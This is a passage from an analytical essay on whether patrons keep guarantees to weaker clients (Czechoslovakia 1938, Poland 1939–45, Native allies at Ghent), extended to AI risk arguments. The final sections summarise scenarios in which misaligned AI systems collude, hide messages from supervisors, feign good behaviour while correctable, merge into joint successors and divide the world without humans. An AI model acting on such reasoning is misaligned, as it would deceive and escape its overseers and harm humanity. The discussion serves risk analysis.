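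The term that hurt Czechoslovakia most was p, the chance of a successful defence. Once the Chiefs of Staff had advised that nothing could save the country, London put p close to zero, which made pV close to zero however large V was. The condition for standing firm then becomes R > C + G. With the earlier invented numbers, a C of 8 and a G of 2, the patron's loss from breaking its promise would have to exceed 10 for it to stand firm, compared with 5 when the defence had an even chance. Beneš had relied on his country's value to others to keep it safe, but a patron has no reason to take that value into account if it thinks the cause is lost.

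The remaining term, R, was low. Britain had no treaty with Czechoslovakia to break. France did, but it shared the decision with Britain and obtained Czechoslovakia's consent to the surrender before any attack could bring the treaty into force. R rose for a few days after Godesberg, when Hitler's terms made the surrender too obvious, and fell again once the Munich agreement provided a more orderly procedure.

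The British calculation also left out what Germany would gain by taking Czechoslovakia without a war. In a war, Germany would have lost men and equipment, and the defenders could have wrecked factories and destroyed stocks of arms. By using negotiation and threats instead, Germany got nearly all of the factories and arms intact. A patron should count that difference against the deal, and in this case it was large. Oliver Stanley, a member of Chamberlain's Cabinet, did ask how Britain would stand if it gave up Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later, but he asked so late that the Chiefs of Staff never finished their study and the Cabinet never discussed it.

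## The view that a public pledge binds the patron: Poland, 1939–1945

People who trust public pledges agree with the pessimists that a patron weighs the harm to itself from fighting against the harm from deserting its client. But they argue that a clear public promise can make desertion harm the patron more, at home and abroad, than a war would, so that it will fight even for a client it would otherwise have abandoned.

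On this view, Czechoslovakia was abandoned in 1938 because Britain had promised it nothing and France could use Britain as an excuse not to act. Six months after Munich, Britain gave Poland the public promise that Czechoslovakia had lacked. When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Britain and France declared war, although Germany had attacked neither of them. History Today's *A Fatal Guarantee* opens with the British diplomat William Strang's remark about the guarantee: "It was in virtue of this that we went to war."

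Poland is the obvious case for trusting pledges, but an awkward one, because Germany and the Soviet Union conquered the whole country within about five weeks. The guarantee raises three questions with different answers: whether it deterred Germany, whether Britain and France kept it, and whether it saved Poland.

### What Chamberlain promised

On 31 March 1939 Neville Chamberlain told the House of Commons that the British government would feel bound at once to lend Poland "all support in their power" if any action "clearly threatened Polish independence" and the Polish government "accordingly considered it vital to resist with their national forces" (Chamberlain 1939, reprinted as *The Western Guarantee of Polish Independence, March 31, 1939*). He added that France took the same position. The promise was meant to last only while Britain consulted other governments about a wider arrangement.

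Chamberlain promised to defend Poland's independence but did not mention its borders. This left room for Germany to gain some territory with British consent, and Germany was widely known to want Danzig, a Baltic port at the mouth of the Vistula. The city had been 96 percent German before the First World War, according to *The Anglo-Polish Guarantee* (Lovett, 1975). To give Poland access to the sea, the peacemakers had made Danzig a Free City under the League of Nations, with Poland in charge of its foreign relations. Germany had been asking for the city back since October 1938. It also wanted a road of its own across the Corridor, the strip of Polish land that separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany.

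The day after Chamberlain spoke, The Times explained that the guarantee did not cover all of Poland's territory and hinted that Poland should negotiate. Offstein (1966), in *The British Guarantee to Poland, March 31, 1939*, believes the government inspired the article. The Polish ambassador, Edward Raczyński, protested angrily, and the Foreign Office issued a correction. But Chamberlain himself had wanted to announce, along with the guarantee, an offer to help Germany and Poland reach a settlement, as Kornat (2021) relates in *Poland and the Origins of the Second World War*. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, talked him out of the offer because it would remind people of the months before Munich.

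The statement also seemed to let Poland decide when Britain would go to war, since the Polish government would judge what it was vital to resist. Kornat disputes this, arguing that Britain kept the right to decide whether Polish independence was under threat. On 3 May Chamberlain told the Cabinet that it was hard to be sure whether a German takeover of Danzig would threaten Polish independence, and that the answer depended on Germany's intentions. The text is consistent with Kornat's reading, because it did not say who would decide whether a threat was clear. In practice Britain had less freedom, because its government could hardly have denied that there was a threat if Polish soldiers had been fighting German ones.

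### Why Britain gave the guarantee

Two weeks earlier the government had refused to make such a pledge. On 15 March, as German troops occupied Prague, MPs called for a united front against Germany. Sir John Simon, the chancellor of the exchequer, feared entrapment and warned them against "extensive, indefinite commitments" that would let many foreign countries control British policy.

Offstein explains the change mainly by public opinion. The occupation of Prague discredited the Munich agreement, and some of Chamberlain's own supporters began to demand a stronger policy. On 16 March the Romanian minister in London falsely claimed that Germany was about to attack his country, and at the end of the month a British journalist reported that Poland would be next. In Offstein's account, the government wanted a gesture that would satisfy the public without provoking Germany, and it made a promise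 in haste because of the rumours about Poland.

Kornat puts more weight on strategy. Chamberlain feared that once Germany had made a vassal of Poland, it would turn all its forces west. On 27 March ministers thought they had to choose between doing nothing and fighting a ruinous war. A guarantee offered a third possibility, since Hitler might not risk fighting Britain, France and Poland together. In the same discussions Halifax said that Britain probably could not stop Germany from overrunning Poland or Romania. The ministers therefore hoped to deter an attack on Poland but had no plan for defeating one.

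The military advice was mixed, and historians report it differently. On 14 March the army's General Staff thought it unwise to rely much on Polish help. The government historians' *What's the context* reports that the Chiefs of Staff told Chamberlain that if Britain had to fight Germany, it had better do so in alliance with Poland and France. Kornat, however, writes that Chamberlain made his declaration against the general staff's opposition. Both accounts may be right, since the soldiers could have wanted Poland as an ally in a war that was coming anyway and still disliked a public promise that might start one before Britain was ready.

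### The treaty of 25 August

Józef Beck, the Polish foreign minister, visited London in early April and agreed to make the promise mutual. Britain and Poland did not sign the full treaty until 25 August. Two days earlier, Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact, with a secret protocol that divided Poland between them.

In their treaty, Britain and Poland promised each other all the support in their power if "a European Power" attacked either of them. They made a similar promise about threats to their independence short of invasion, and agreed not to make a separate peace. A secret protocol defined the European power as Germany. If any other country attacked, they would only consult each other. The protocol also listed Danzig among the cases in which Poland could call for help, which removed the doubt left by Chamberlain's statement.

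This protocol protected Britain from being drawn into a war with the Soviet Union. The Polish government knew of the limit and accepted it, but the published treaty did not reveal it. In October 1939, after Soviet troops had occupied eastern Poland, a British minister told the House of Commons that both governments had understood the agreement to cover only German aggression.

### Whether the guarantee deterred Germany

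Hitler had set the attack on Poland for 26 August. On the afternoon of the 25th he learned that Britain was signing its treaty with Poland and that Italy was not ready to join the war. He called off the attack that evening, after some units had already started to move.

This suggests that the pledge had some effect. Hitler had expected the Soviet pact to make Britain back down, and the treaty showed that it had not. But he heard from London and Rome within hours, so it is hard to know which of them stopped him. He attacked on 1 September, after using the short delay to try to separate Britain from Poland. He had offered to guarantee the British Empire, and then demanded that Poland send an envoy with full powers to Berlin within a day.

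Hitler could discount the pledge without expecting Britain to break it. Kornat reports that on 22 August Hitler told his senior officers that Britain and France would do no more than blockade Germany, which could live on its own production and on Russian supplies. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, had told a group of officers in June that the guarantee would not prevent Germany from crushing Poland. Both men were right about the weeks that followed. To deter an enemy who reasons this way, a patron must persuade him that it will fight effectively, not only that it will declare war.

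British diplomacy weakened the warning further. On 9 August Halifax assured the German ambassador that Britain was doing all it could to encourage moderation in Poland. Offstein concludes that the government combined firmness with appeasement and so led the British public and the German leaders to expect opposite things.

### Whether it provoked the war

Some critics think the guarantee did harm by giving Warsaw a say over whether Britain went to war, as Simon had feared, and by making both sides less willing to compromise. They argue that Poland could refuse to discuss Danzig because it had the British Empire's backing, and that Hitler took the guarantee as a challenge. The dates give this argument some support. On 3 April, three days after Chamberlain's statement, Hitler issued a directive to prepare an attack on Poland. On 28 April he renounced Germany's non-aggression pact with Poland,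 citing the Polish agreement with Britain. Several Polish historians have made a related complaint. Kornat cites Henryk Batowski, who argued that by accepting a promise with nothing behind it, Poland put itself on course for a war in which it could not get real help.

The main reply on the Polish side is that Poland's leaders had already definitively rejected the German demands in January 1939 and decided to fight for independence even without allies. *Poland's Foreign Policy* (1986) also warns against overestimating the guarantee's effect on Polish policy, because some of the events that culminated in March had begun long before.

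The guarantee changed what the Poles expected from their allies. On 29 March 1939, two days before it was announced, the Polish ambassador in Paris, Juliusz Łukasiewicz, wrote that Britain and France had not fulfilled a single international commitment in twenty years. After Foreign Minister Beck visited London, his ministry came to count on a second front in the west. The Poles would probably have refused Hitler's terms in any case, but they now believed Britain and France would fight alongside them.

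Hitler wanted much more than Danzig. He told his generals on 23 May that the real issue was living space in the east. Kornat argues that if Poland had given way, it would have become Germany's junior partner, with no means of improving its position. He writes partly to defend Polish diplomacy against what he considers unfair treatment by Western historians, so his claim that Poland had no choice calls for a little caution. But Czechoslovakia's fate is good reason to doubt that concessions would have satisfied Hitler. Without a guarantee, the most likely outcomes were a German war against Poland alone or a Polish surrender. Either would have left Germany free to turn west when it chose.

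Another criticism is that Britain promised to defend Poland before it had any agreement with Stalin. He could now expect Germany to face a war in the west if it marched towards his border, so he had less need to offer Britain anything in return. Poland also had less reason to accept Soviet help, and in August it refused to let the Soviet army cross its territory. Kornat quotes one historian who calls the early guarantee rash, but replies that Britain would first have had to bring Poland and the Soviet Union to an agreement, which their conflicting interests made impossible. That may well be true, but the guarantee still took away some of Britain's bargaining power with both countries.

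The British also worked hard to keep Poland from starting a war. Officials in London worried that Poland might seize Danzig, so in July they sent General Edmund Ironside to Warsaw, chiefly to make sure that the Poles would not give Germany a pretext. Poland did not seize Danzig, and on 29 August it postponed its general mobilisation at the request of the British and French ambassadors, who feared provoking Hitler. Parts of the Polish army were still assembling when the invasion began.

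Poland is therefore not an example of a reckless client dragging its patron into a fight. Britain did give up some of its freedom to choose when and over what to fight, but any believable guarantee limits the guarantor in this way.

### Whether Britain and France kept their promise

Germany invaded Poland early on 1 September. Britain and France demanded that it withdraw but set no deadline. Italy proposed a conference, which greatly interested Georges Bonnet, still the French foreign minister. On the evening of 2 September Chamberlain told the House of Commons that Germany had not yet replied. MPs on both sides were furious, and several of his ministers insisted on an ultimatum. Britain delivered one the next morning and was at war by 11:15, and France followed that afternoon.

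These two days support the view that a public pledge binds the patron. Bonnet would gladly have accepted a negotiated settlement, and Parliament had cheered when Chamberlain accepted one a year earlier. But in September 1939 MPs would not tolerate even a delay, because they had all heard the promise to Poland.

In terms of the earlier inequality, the pledge had raised R, the patron's loss from breaking its word. The British government was nearly as pessimistic about Poland's chances as it had been about Czechoslovakia's, but it still declared war. It also had reasons besides the pledge. After Germany occupied Prague, many people in Britain believed that Germany meant to dominate Europe, so more was at stake than Poland. The Allies also expected to win a long war even if Poland fell.

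The military promises were more specific than the political one. In May 1939 the Polish war minister, General Tadeusz Kasprzycki, and the French commander-in-chief, General Maurice Gamelin, agreed on a protocol in Paris. French forces would act automatically if Germany attacked Poland, or if a German threat to Poland's vital interests in Danzig led Poland to take up arms. British officers who visited Warsaw that summer added assurances about bombing.

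| What the patrons promised | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| French air attacks | Immediately | Did not bomb Germany |
| French offensives with limited aims | From about the third day | Advanced a few miles into the Saar from 7 September |
| A full French offensive, once Germany's main effort was against Poland | From the fifteenth day | Decided against it on 12 September |
| British bombing of military targets in Germany | Once war began | Raided warships but spared targets on land |

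Polish generals built their plans around this help. They expected to fight alone for six to eight weeks and lose territory, but meant to preserve the army until an offensive in the west drew German divisions away. Like Beneš a year earlier, Beck trusted his allies' self-interest rather than their sense of honour, since France would never have a better time to attack than while most of the German army was in Poland.

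At a conference in London on 4–5 May, more than a week before Kasprzycki reached Paris, the British and French staffs had agreed to stay on the defensive at first and to let Poland's fate depend on the outcome of the whole war. Gamelin did not tell his Polish visitors this. He later claimed that the French phrase they had taken to mean the main body of his army meant only a part of it. The protocol was also not yet in force, because it depended on a political agreement that Bonnet put off signing. France signed on 4 September, the fourth day of the invasion. Gamelin admitted in his memoirs that the delay had privately pleased him.

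Kornat thinks the Allies made promises they did not intend to keep because they feared that Poland would otherwise give in to Germany and join it. They wanted a Polish front to occupy the German army while they prepared. Although a pledge can bind a patron, the patron can also use it to keep its client fighting.

Britain was cautious with money too. When Poland asked for large loans to buy arms, the British first demanded that it devalue its currency, and they repeatedly cut the sum on offer. In July, Marshal Edward Śmigły-Rydz, the Polish commander-in-chief, asked why Britain was handling the financial talks so foolishly if it was as determined as its generals claimed. In August Britain granted export credits of about £8 million, too late for Poland to receive much before the invasion. On 7 September, with German troops deep inside Poland, the Allies agreed to provide another £5 million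 and 600 million francs.

That same day French troops began to cross the German border into the Saar. Eleven infantry divisions moved slowly through lightly defended country and halted in front of the Siegfried Line, Germany's western fortifications. On 12 September British and French leaders met at Abbeville, France, as the Supreme War Council, without a Polish representative. Gamelin said he did not intend to throw his army against the main German defences. Chamberlain approved. He thought that time favoured the Allies and that only victory in the war could really help Poland. The British also argued against bombing Germany, partly because their own factories were vulnerable to retaliation. Nobody told the Polish government what the council had decided, and its ambassadors went on pleading for air attacks.

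Historians still disagree about whether France could have done more. The French colonel Adolphe Goutard and the journalist Jon Kimche believed that the Allies wasted a great opportunity, because the German army could not have held off a serious attack in the west while it was fighting in Poland. The Polish military historian Marian Zgórniak counts only 29 combat-ready French divisions, which were short of heavy artillery. An army attacking fortifications needs about three times the defender's strength, and the first four British divisions did not arrive until October. Zgórniak estimates that France could not have launched a serious assault before the second half of September, by which time Poland had lost the campaign. But even he finds it difficult to explain why the Allied air forces did so little.

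If Zgórniak is right about the army, France had a good excuse for not attacking, but it had no excuse for promising to attack. Another French military historian, Pierre Lyet, thought Gamelin should have told Kasprzycki that France could not start bombing at once and could begin a land offensive only on the thirtieth day, within about twenty kilometres of the Siegfried Line. Kornat is confident that Poland would still have fought. But it might have fought differently. A Polish staff study of 1936 had found that the army would have a better chance of surviving alone for six or seven weeks if it defended the country east of the Vistula. Its author rejected that plan because most of the industry and reserves lay west of the river.

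Britain could argue that it had never specified what support was in its power, but France had given dates and did not keep to them.

### Whether the guarantee saved Poland

On 17 September the Soviet army invaded Poland from the east. A week earlier the British ambassador in Moscow had warned that inaction in the west and the speed of the German advance might tempt the Soviet government to take its share. Kornat believes that Stalin would have held back if Britain and France had been fighting in earnest. This is plausible, but nobody has found evidence that settles it. The Allies did not declare war on the Soviet Union, and the secret protocol obliged Britain only to consult Poland.

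Poland did not surrender. A new government formed in France and moved to London in 1940, and Polish soldiers, sailors and airmen fought beside the British until the end of the war. They had reason to hope that an Allied victory would restore their country.

Poland's position changed in June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Britain now had an ally that was much more powerful than Poland and wanted to keep the eastern half of the country. In July Anthony Eden, now foreign secretary, assured the Polish government that Britain did not recognise any territorial changes made in Poland since August 1939. He then told the House of Commons that this assurance did not guarantee any frontiers.

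Chamberlain's choice of words in March 1939 had become important again by 1944. That year Władysław Kulski, a Polish diplomat, argued in a legal note that Britain must have accepted some obligation about Poland's borders, because it had treated the crossing of one of them in 1939 as a reason to go to war. His argument was reasonable, but it concerned the border with Germany, and Poland was about to lose land in the east.

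In April 1943 the Soviet Union broke off relations with the Polish government in London after it asked the Red Cross to investigate mass graves at Katyn, where the Soviet secret police had shot thousands of Polish officers in 1940. At the end of that year Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin met in Tehran without any Polish representative. Churchill used three matches to show how Poland could move westward. The Soviet Union would keep most of what it had taken in 1939, and Poland would receive German land in exchange. Roosevelt told Stalin privately that he agreed but could not say so publicly before the 1944 election because he needed Polish American votes.

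The three leaders reached this settlement without consulting the Polish government, which for months did not know how far it had gone. Its prime minister, Stanisław Mikołajczyk, found out in Moscow in October 1944, when the Soviet foreign minister told him in front of Churchill what the leaders had agreed. Churchill then pressed him hard to accept the new border.

The three leaders met again at Yalta in February 1945, when the Soviet army already held nearly all of Poland. They confirmed Poland's eastern border and agreed that the Polish government installed by the Soviet Union would take in some democratic leaders from Poland and abroad and then hold free elections. In the House of Commons, twenty-five MPs voted for an amendment regretting the transfer of an ally's territory to another power, and nearly four hundred voted against it. On 5 July 1945 Britain and the United States recognised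 the enlarged government and withdrew recognition from the Polish government-in-exile in London. The communists did not hold the elections until January 1947, and they falsified the results.

Defenders of Yalta say that Churchill and Roosevelt had little left to bargain with. Only another war could have removed the Soviet army from Poland, and both leaders still needed that army's help against Germany and, they thought, Japan. In the inequality, p was close to zero and C was very large. R was also low, because Britain had promised to defend Poland only against Germany.

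This account is fair for February 1945 but weaker for Tehran. In late 1943 the Soviet army had not yet reached Poland's pre-war border, and Stalin badly wanted an Allied invasion of France. Churchill and Roosevelt gave away their consent while it still mattered to him. If they had withheld it, Stalin would probably have controlled Poland anyway, because his army would cross it on the way to Berlin, but they could have refused to endorse the result.

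According to Kornat, Poland's underlying weakness was that it could not do without the West, while the West could give up Poland, either by an agreement with Germany or by concessions to Russia. He treats Munich as the symbol of the first course and Yalta as the symbol of the second. The pledge of 1939 helped to rule out an agreement with Germany, but Britain had never promised Poland anything that would rule out concessions to Russia.

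## The view that rival AI systems would settle matters without humans

At Tehran in 1943, the three strongest Allies agreed on new borders for Poland without any Polish representatives present. Some people who study the dangers of AI think all of humanity could end up in Poland's position. They expect powerful AI systems with different aims to find it easier to make agreements with one another than with humans, and to divide up the world without consulting anyone else.

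This view is bleaker than ordinary distrust of protectors. Britain and France gave up Czechoslovakia under threat of war, but they still worked to get its consent. The AI systems in this argument have promised people nothing and answer to no voters or parliament.

### Property rights among AIs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they reply to people who hope that AIs would need laws and property rights to live with one another, and that the same rules would protect humans. The economist Robin Hanson compared this future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly want law-abiding neighbours. Hanson thought that if AIs used the same law with people as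 with one another, humans could live comfortably on their savings for a long time.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure there would be several AIs, since one might gain a lead and take control of everything. But if there were several, they could agree to leave each other's property alone without extending the agreement to people. Other AIs would not regard an AI that took from humans as a thief, just as a farmer's neighbours do not regard him as a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. The legal protections humans give animals, such as limited laws for pets and ecosystems, hardly go beyond what suits human values and tastes.

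Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws make mice its rulers and the owners of most of its property. Nobody could predict when the revolution would come or what government would follow, but the humans living there would soon hold nearly all the power. They think an Earth that belonged to humans would be just as unstable if it also had far more capable AIs.

AIs might also have ways of trusting one another that people lack. One AI could let another inspect its mind to check that it was honest. If that proved too hard, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or two of them could jointly oversee the building of a third to represent them both. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could take part in such a project, because humans would not know how to design a trustworthy mind and could not tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

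Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had suggested mergers of this kind long before, in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008). The piece began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds others, since the people who run a company do not always serve its owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to pursue their combined aims. They might bargain over its design, build it somewhere both could watch, transfer their resources to it in stages and then shut themselves down.

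In the simplest version, the new AI would judge each outcome by a weighted sum:

U = wA + (1 − w)B

Here A and B are what the outcome is worth to each of the two original AIs, and w is the weight they have agreed to give A. If neither A nor B includes any concern for people, neither does U, whatever w is.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concluded that AIs that could merge would have no reason to keep the peace among themselves by law, let alone by the law that protected humans. Hanson's proposal to make human legal institutions survive into the age of AI would then probably be futile.

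### A tribe between two nations

Thane Ruthenis thinks AIs would probably use such advanced methods but could exclude humans without them. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, he imagines several AIs of roughly equal ability, none reliably on people's side. People might try to play them off against one another, for example by having each AI supervise another. The AIs have no loyalty to each other, so it seems at least some would side with humans.

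Ruthenis first goes through the usual replies. AIs might hide messages to one another in ordinary text. Very good reasoners might also think so alike that they could predict one another and cooperate without communicating, as two criminals who know each other well might separately give the police the same alibi. But he bases his main argument on a more familiar case, that of oligarchs who fear and hate each other but still manage to exploit a country's poor together. He thinks they can do this because they communicate faster and more fully with each other than with the poor. Each round of talks gives the powerful another chance to adjust the terms in their own favour, usually without the weak there to object.

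He illustrates this with a story about a pre-industrial tribe whose land is wanted by two industrial nations that are old enemies. A clever member of the tribe knows where to find the resources both nations want. He talks to both sides, passes some of each side's information to the other, and finally offers to help one trap its rival in return for protection and a share of the wealth.

The nation he approaches takes the offer seriously, but its representatives meet the enemy nation many times before they meet him again. The two nations share a history and understand each other's hints, and both can see what he is doing. They are also negotiating over larger matters, perhaps a trade treaty. At one meeting, the nation he approached gains a small advantage by hinting that the tribe dislikes the enemy. This makes the enemy more suspicious and harder to trap, so his offer is worth less. After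 a few more such exchanges, the enemy knows roughly what he has proposed and makes a better offer, and the two nations cheat the tribe together.

G, the rival's offer in the earlier inequality, was small in 1938. Ruthenis describes how G can grow during the talks, since the rival learns what the client has offered and can outbid it. He expects humans to have little to offer. An AI might welcome a small reward from its human supervisors, but it would care much more about its share of everything else, which it would be negotiating with other AIs.

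Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Dai and compared AIs to the European colonial powers, which fought each other constantly but divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American who expects to benefit from the laws that keep the peace among Europeans, and plans to register his people as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. Kokotajlo says he would have been "disastrously wrong". AIs might compete furiously or even go to war and still leave humans out of their eventual settlement, as European powers often left out their native allies.

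One reader of Ruthenis's essay objected that colonisers mostly raced and fought each other rather than cooperating. Native peoples also fared very differently from one another. The Cherokees did much better than the Pequots, and this reader thought it had mattered which colonisers native peoples sided with. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off by playing both sides. The Cherokees are not a very encouraging example, since the United States forced most of them off their land in the 1830s.

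### Britain's Native American allies at Ghent

The end of the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States is a good test of Kokotajlo's comparison, because Britain did try to get something for its Native American allies.

Native leaders around the Great Lakes understood Europeans far better than the schemer in Ruthenis's story did. According to Cochran and Boles's *The Historical Context Preceding Treaty Negotiation in the 1820s*, they had used European rivalries to win good terms for at least half a century. They could turn to France when British settlers threatened their land, and to Britain when French traders offered poor terms. After Britain defeated France in North America in 1760, it cut its support for the Native nations, but it changed this policy after they rose against it in 1763. Later they balanced Britain against the United States. The method worked while two powers were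 competing for the Native nations' help and those nations could fight effectively themselves.

In 1812 many of them joined Britain under Tecumseh, a Shawnee leader who had built an alliance of several nations. They played a major part in capturing Detroit. Tecumseh died in battle in 1813, and no one of equal standing replaced him. But the allies still had territory to bargain with. According to *Toward the Black Hawk War* (2012), Britain and its Native allies firmly held the region from Mackinac Island to the Mississippi by the end of the war.

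British and American delegates met at Ghent, in what is now Belgium, in August 1814. The British said they would sign no peace unless it included their Native allies and gave them a territory with fixed borders. Under their terms, neither country could ever acquire land there, even by purchase. They proposed basing the border on the line in the 1795 Treaty of Greenville between the United States and several Native nations. The American delegates replied that perhaps a hundred thousand American citizens already lived on the Native side of that line. The British answered that those settlers would have to "make their own arrangements and provide for themselves".

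Britain wanted this territory mainly as a barrier between the United States and Canada. Henry Goulburn, one of the British delegates, admitted this to John Quincy Adams, his American counterpart, on 1 September. The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, had already told the prime minister that the territorial demands were a matter of expediency and not worth a breakdown of the talks. The Cabinet worried that if the talks failed over the demands, all parties in America would unite behind the war.

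The Americans refused to discuss a permanent border. They argued that Native people living within the United States were not independent nations, so Britain could not treat them as allies in a peace settlement. But on 9 September they said that once there was peace with Britain, the United States would also make peace with the Native nations and restore them to their prewar position.

Ten days later Britain dropped its demand for a permanent border and insisted only that its allies should have peace and recover the rights and territories they had held in 1811, before the fighting began. On 8 October the British delegates presented an article with these terms and threatened to end the talks if it was refused, although it was close to what the Americans had already offered. The Americans accepted it within a week.

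Britain made this concession before bad news from America arrived in October, so it was not a response to defeat. Soon after Britain dropped the border, news reached London that British troops had captured Washington, but the Cabinet chose not to ask for more. After the October news, the British proposed that each side keep the places it held, with some adjustments. This would have left them the fort on Mackinac, but they soon dropped this proposal too.

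Three British and five American delegates signed the *Treaty of Peace and Amity* on 24 December 1814, but no Native representative did. Article IX required the United States to end its hostilities with the Native nations and "forthwith to restore" the possessions, rights and privileges they had enjoyed or been entitled to in 1811, provided they stopped fighting. Britain accepted the same duty towards any Native nations it was fighting. But Article I required both countries to return captured territory, so Britain had to hand back the forts that had helped its Native allies resist American expansion.

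The delegates gave the Native nations no way to enforce Article IX and did not specify who would decide whether the United States had kept it. They did set out a procedure for settling their own governments' claims to a few disputed islands in Passamaquoddy Bay, on the Atlantic coast. Each government would appoint a commissioner, and if the two disagreed, a friendly sovereign or state would make a final decision.

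The United States largely ignored Article IX, and Britain showed little interest in enforcing it, according to the National Park Service's *War's End*. In August 1814 General Andrew Jackson had forced the Creeks, in the south, to give up more than 21 million acres. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Treaty of Fort Jackson* says Article IX essentially cancelled that transfer, but the United States kept the land. The article's wording may have helped the United States, because it covered only nations still at war with the country when the Treaty of Ghent was ratified, six months after the Creek treaty. The United States took nearly eight million of the acres from Creeks who had fought as its allies.

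Britain soon reduced or ended its support for its former allies. Black Hawk, a Sauk leader who had fought for Britain, recalled that a British trader came to his village and told his people to go and make peace with the Americans because the British wanted this (reproduced in AccessGenealogy's *Peace between the British and Americans*). Cochran and Boles report that Waa-Ba-Shaw, a Sioux chief, felt that Britain had betrayed his people and refused the gifts it offered him at Mackinac.

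Ghent supports Kokotajlo's prediction about the outcome. Two enemies settled without the weaker party, which lost most of what it had been promised. But the case gives less support to Ruthenis's explanation. The Native nations were absent mainly because the United States denied that they had any right to take part and Britain did not insist that they be included. Better communication between the British and the Americans was at most a small part of the reason, since their delegates quarrelled for months and each new instruction from London took days to arrive.

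The British also differed from the AIs in the argument by wanting something for their allies. They valued the buffer state because it would protect Canada, and perhaps also felt some obligation to people who had fought beside them. These motives were strong enough to get a promise into the treaty, but not to ensure that anyone kept it.

### If one of the AIs cares about people

Ruthenis says that none of the AIs in his scenario cares about people for their own sake. He admits that any of them could include humans in the negotiations, but argues that none would want another party to share with. A friendly AI would have a reason to include them. One of his readers expects partly friendly AIs to form an alliance, with human interests as their common ground, much as the democracies did in the Second World War.

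A friendly AI would also weaken the comparison with hens. A farmer can take eggs from his own hens, but his neighbours will object if he takes them from theirs. If one of the AIs cared about people and was strong enough to object, a rival that harmed them would be harming something the friendly AI valued. Laws already protect pets and some wild places because enough humans care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention these laws as a small exception, but anyone relying on a friendly AI would be depending on that kind of exception.

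Even so, part of the argument still holds, because the friendly AI might be weak. Dai gives a reason to expect this. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning people can shut it down or change how it works. But a corrigible AI would seem unable to merge with one that isn't, because the other AI would not let people switch off their joint successor. If AIs gain much of their strength by merging, this safety measure could leave the friendly AI isolated and outmatched.

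Dai's weighted sum shows how a friendly AI's weakness would affect people if it merged with a rival. Suppose the friendly AI gets a weight of 0.2 and the rival gets 0.8, and that protecting people is worth 10 to the friendly AI. If protecting people means a loss of 2 for the rival, the merged successor values protection at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, so it protects them. If the loss is 3, the total is −0.4 and people lose their protection. The break-even point is a loss of 2.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that a friendly AI with little weight can still protect people if the rival gives up little by leaving them alone, though not if the rival badly wants the land, energy or materials that people need.

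People could also be wrong about which AI is friendly. An AI with other aims would have good reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and they might not discover its real aims until it was bargaining with its rivals. When General Gamelin misled the Poles in 1939, they had officers who understood military plans and could have asked harder questions, but humans dealing with a much more capable AI might not know what to ask. Ruthenis thinks such an AI could give people a convincing but false method for checking its values.

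Or the friendly AI might be strong and truly friendly but vulnerable to threats. A rival that cares nothing for people could threaten to harm them unless the friendly AI gives way, and the friendly AI could not make the same threat in return. The concern for people that leads it to protect them would also let rivals coerce it. It might surrender some people to save the rest, as Britain and France claimed to be doing in September 1938.

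Even a friendly AI might exchange thousands of proposals with its rivals in the time people needed to read one. People would then have to let it decide which of their interests to give up, and might learn of a settlement only afterwards, as Mikołajczyk did in Moscow.

### Whether AIs could make such deals at all

Another critic, Gatlen Culp, accepts that the AIs do not care about people but doubts that they could reach an agreement. Culp is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American AI called Agent-5 makes a deal with a weaker Chinese AI belonging to a company called DeepCent. They build a joint successor whose values are a mixture of theirs. Culp agrees that both might want such a deal, but doubts they could carry it out.

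One difficulty is that if Agent-5 is much more capable than the Chinese AI, the Chinese AI cannot easily verify whether the successor will serve them both. Culp compares this to what economists call a lemons problem, in which a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will not pay the price of a good one. Similarly, the weaker AI would demand better terms to make up for the risk of being cheated, perhaps better than Agent-5 would accept.

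Merging their values would be hard as well. Dai's formula treats an AI's aims as a quantity that someone can write down and multiply by a weight. Culp argues that a real model's values are mixed up with the rest of its structure, so nobody could simply extract them and install them elsewhere. He estimates a roughly 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this accurately, though he says this number and his others are only intuitions.

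The AIs might not have a year to work. In that time, their human overseers could become suspicious, or someone else could build a more capable system, so the AIs might prefer to fight.

Culp then looks for a simpler deal. Suppose that if the two AIs fight, there is a 50 percent chance that both are destroyed, a 40 percent chance that Agent-5 wins and a 10 percent chance that the Chinese AI wins. They could instead agree to a lottery that only one of them would survive. Agent-5 is four times as likely to win a fight, so Culp gives it an 80 percent chance of surviving the lottery and its rival 20 percent, which is double the chance each would have in a fight.

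The AIs could still disagree about the odds of the lottery. If each cares only about its own chance of winning, Agent-5 gains from any lottery that gives it more than 40 percent, and its rival gains as long as Agent-5 gets less than 90 percent. The rival might propose an equal split of the 50 percentage points they save by not fighting.

| Outcome | Fight | Culp's lottery | Lottery with the gain split equally |
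|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| Chinese AI takes control | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Both destroyed | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Culp thinks enforcement is a more serious problem. Each AI would need to be sure that the loser was deleted, without giving the other a chance to strike first. No stronger third party exists to run the lottery and carry out the result. He concludes that this may make any cooperation between the AIs too difficult.

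The lottery could be good or bad for people, depending on what the AIs want. If neither AI cares about people, the lottery removes the chance that both are destroyed, which might be the best result for humans if humans survived the fight. If Agent-5 is friendly, the lottery doubles the chance that a friendly AI ends up in control. People who rely on a friendly AI should therefore not hope that all deals between AIs fail.

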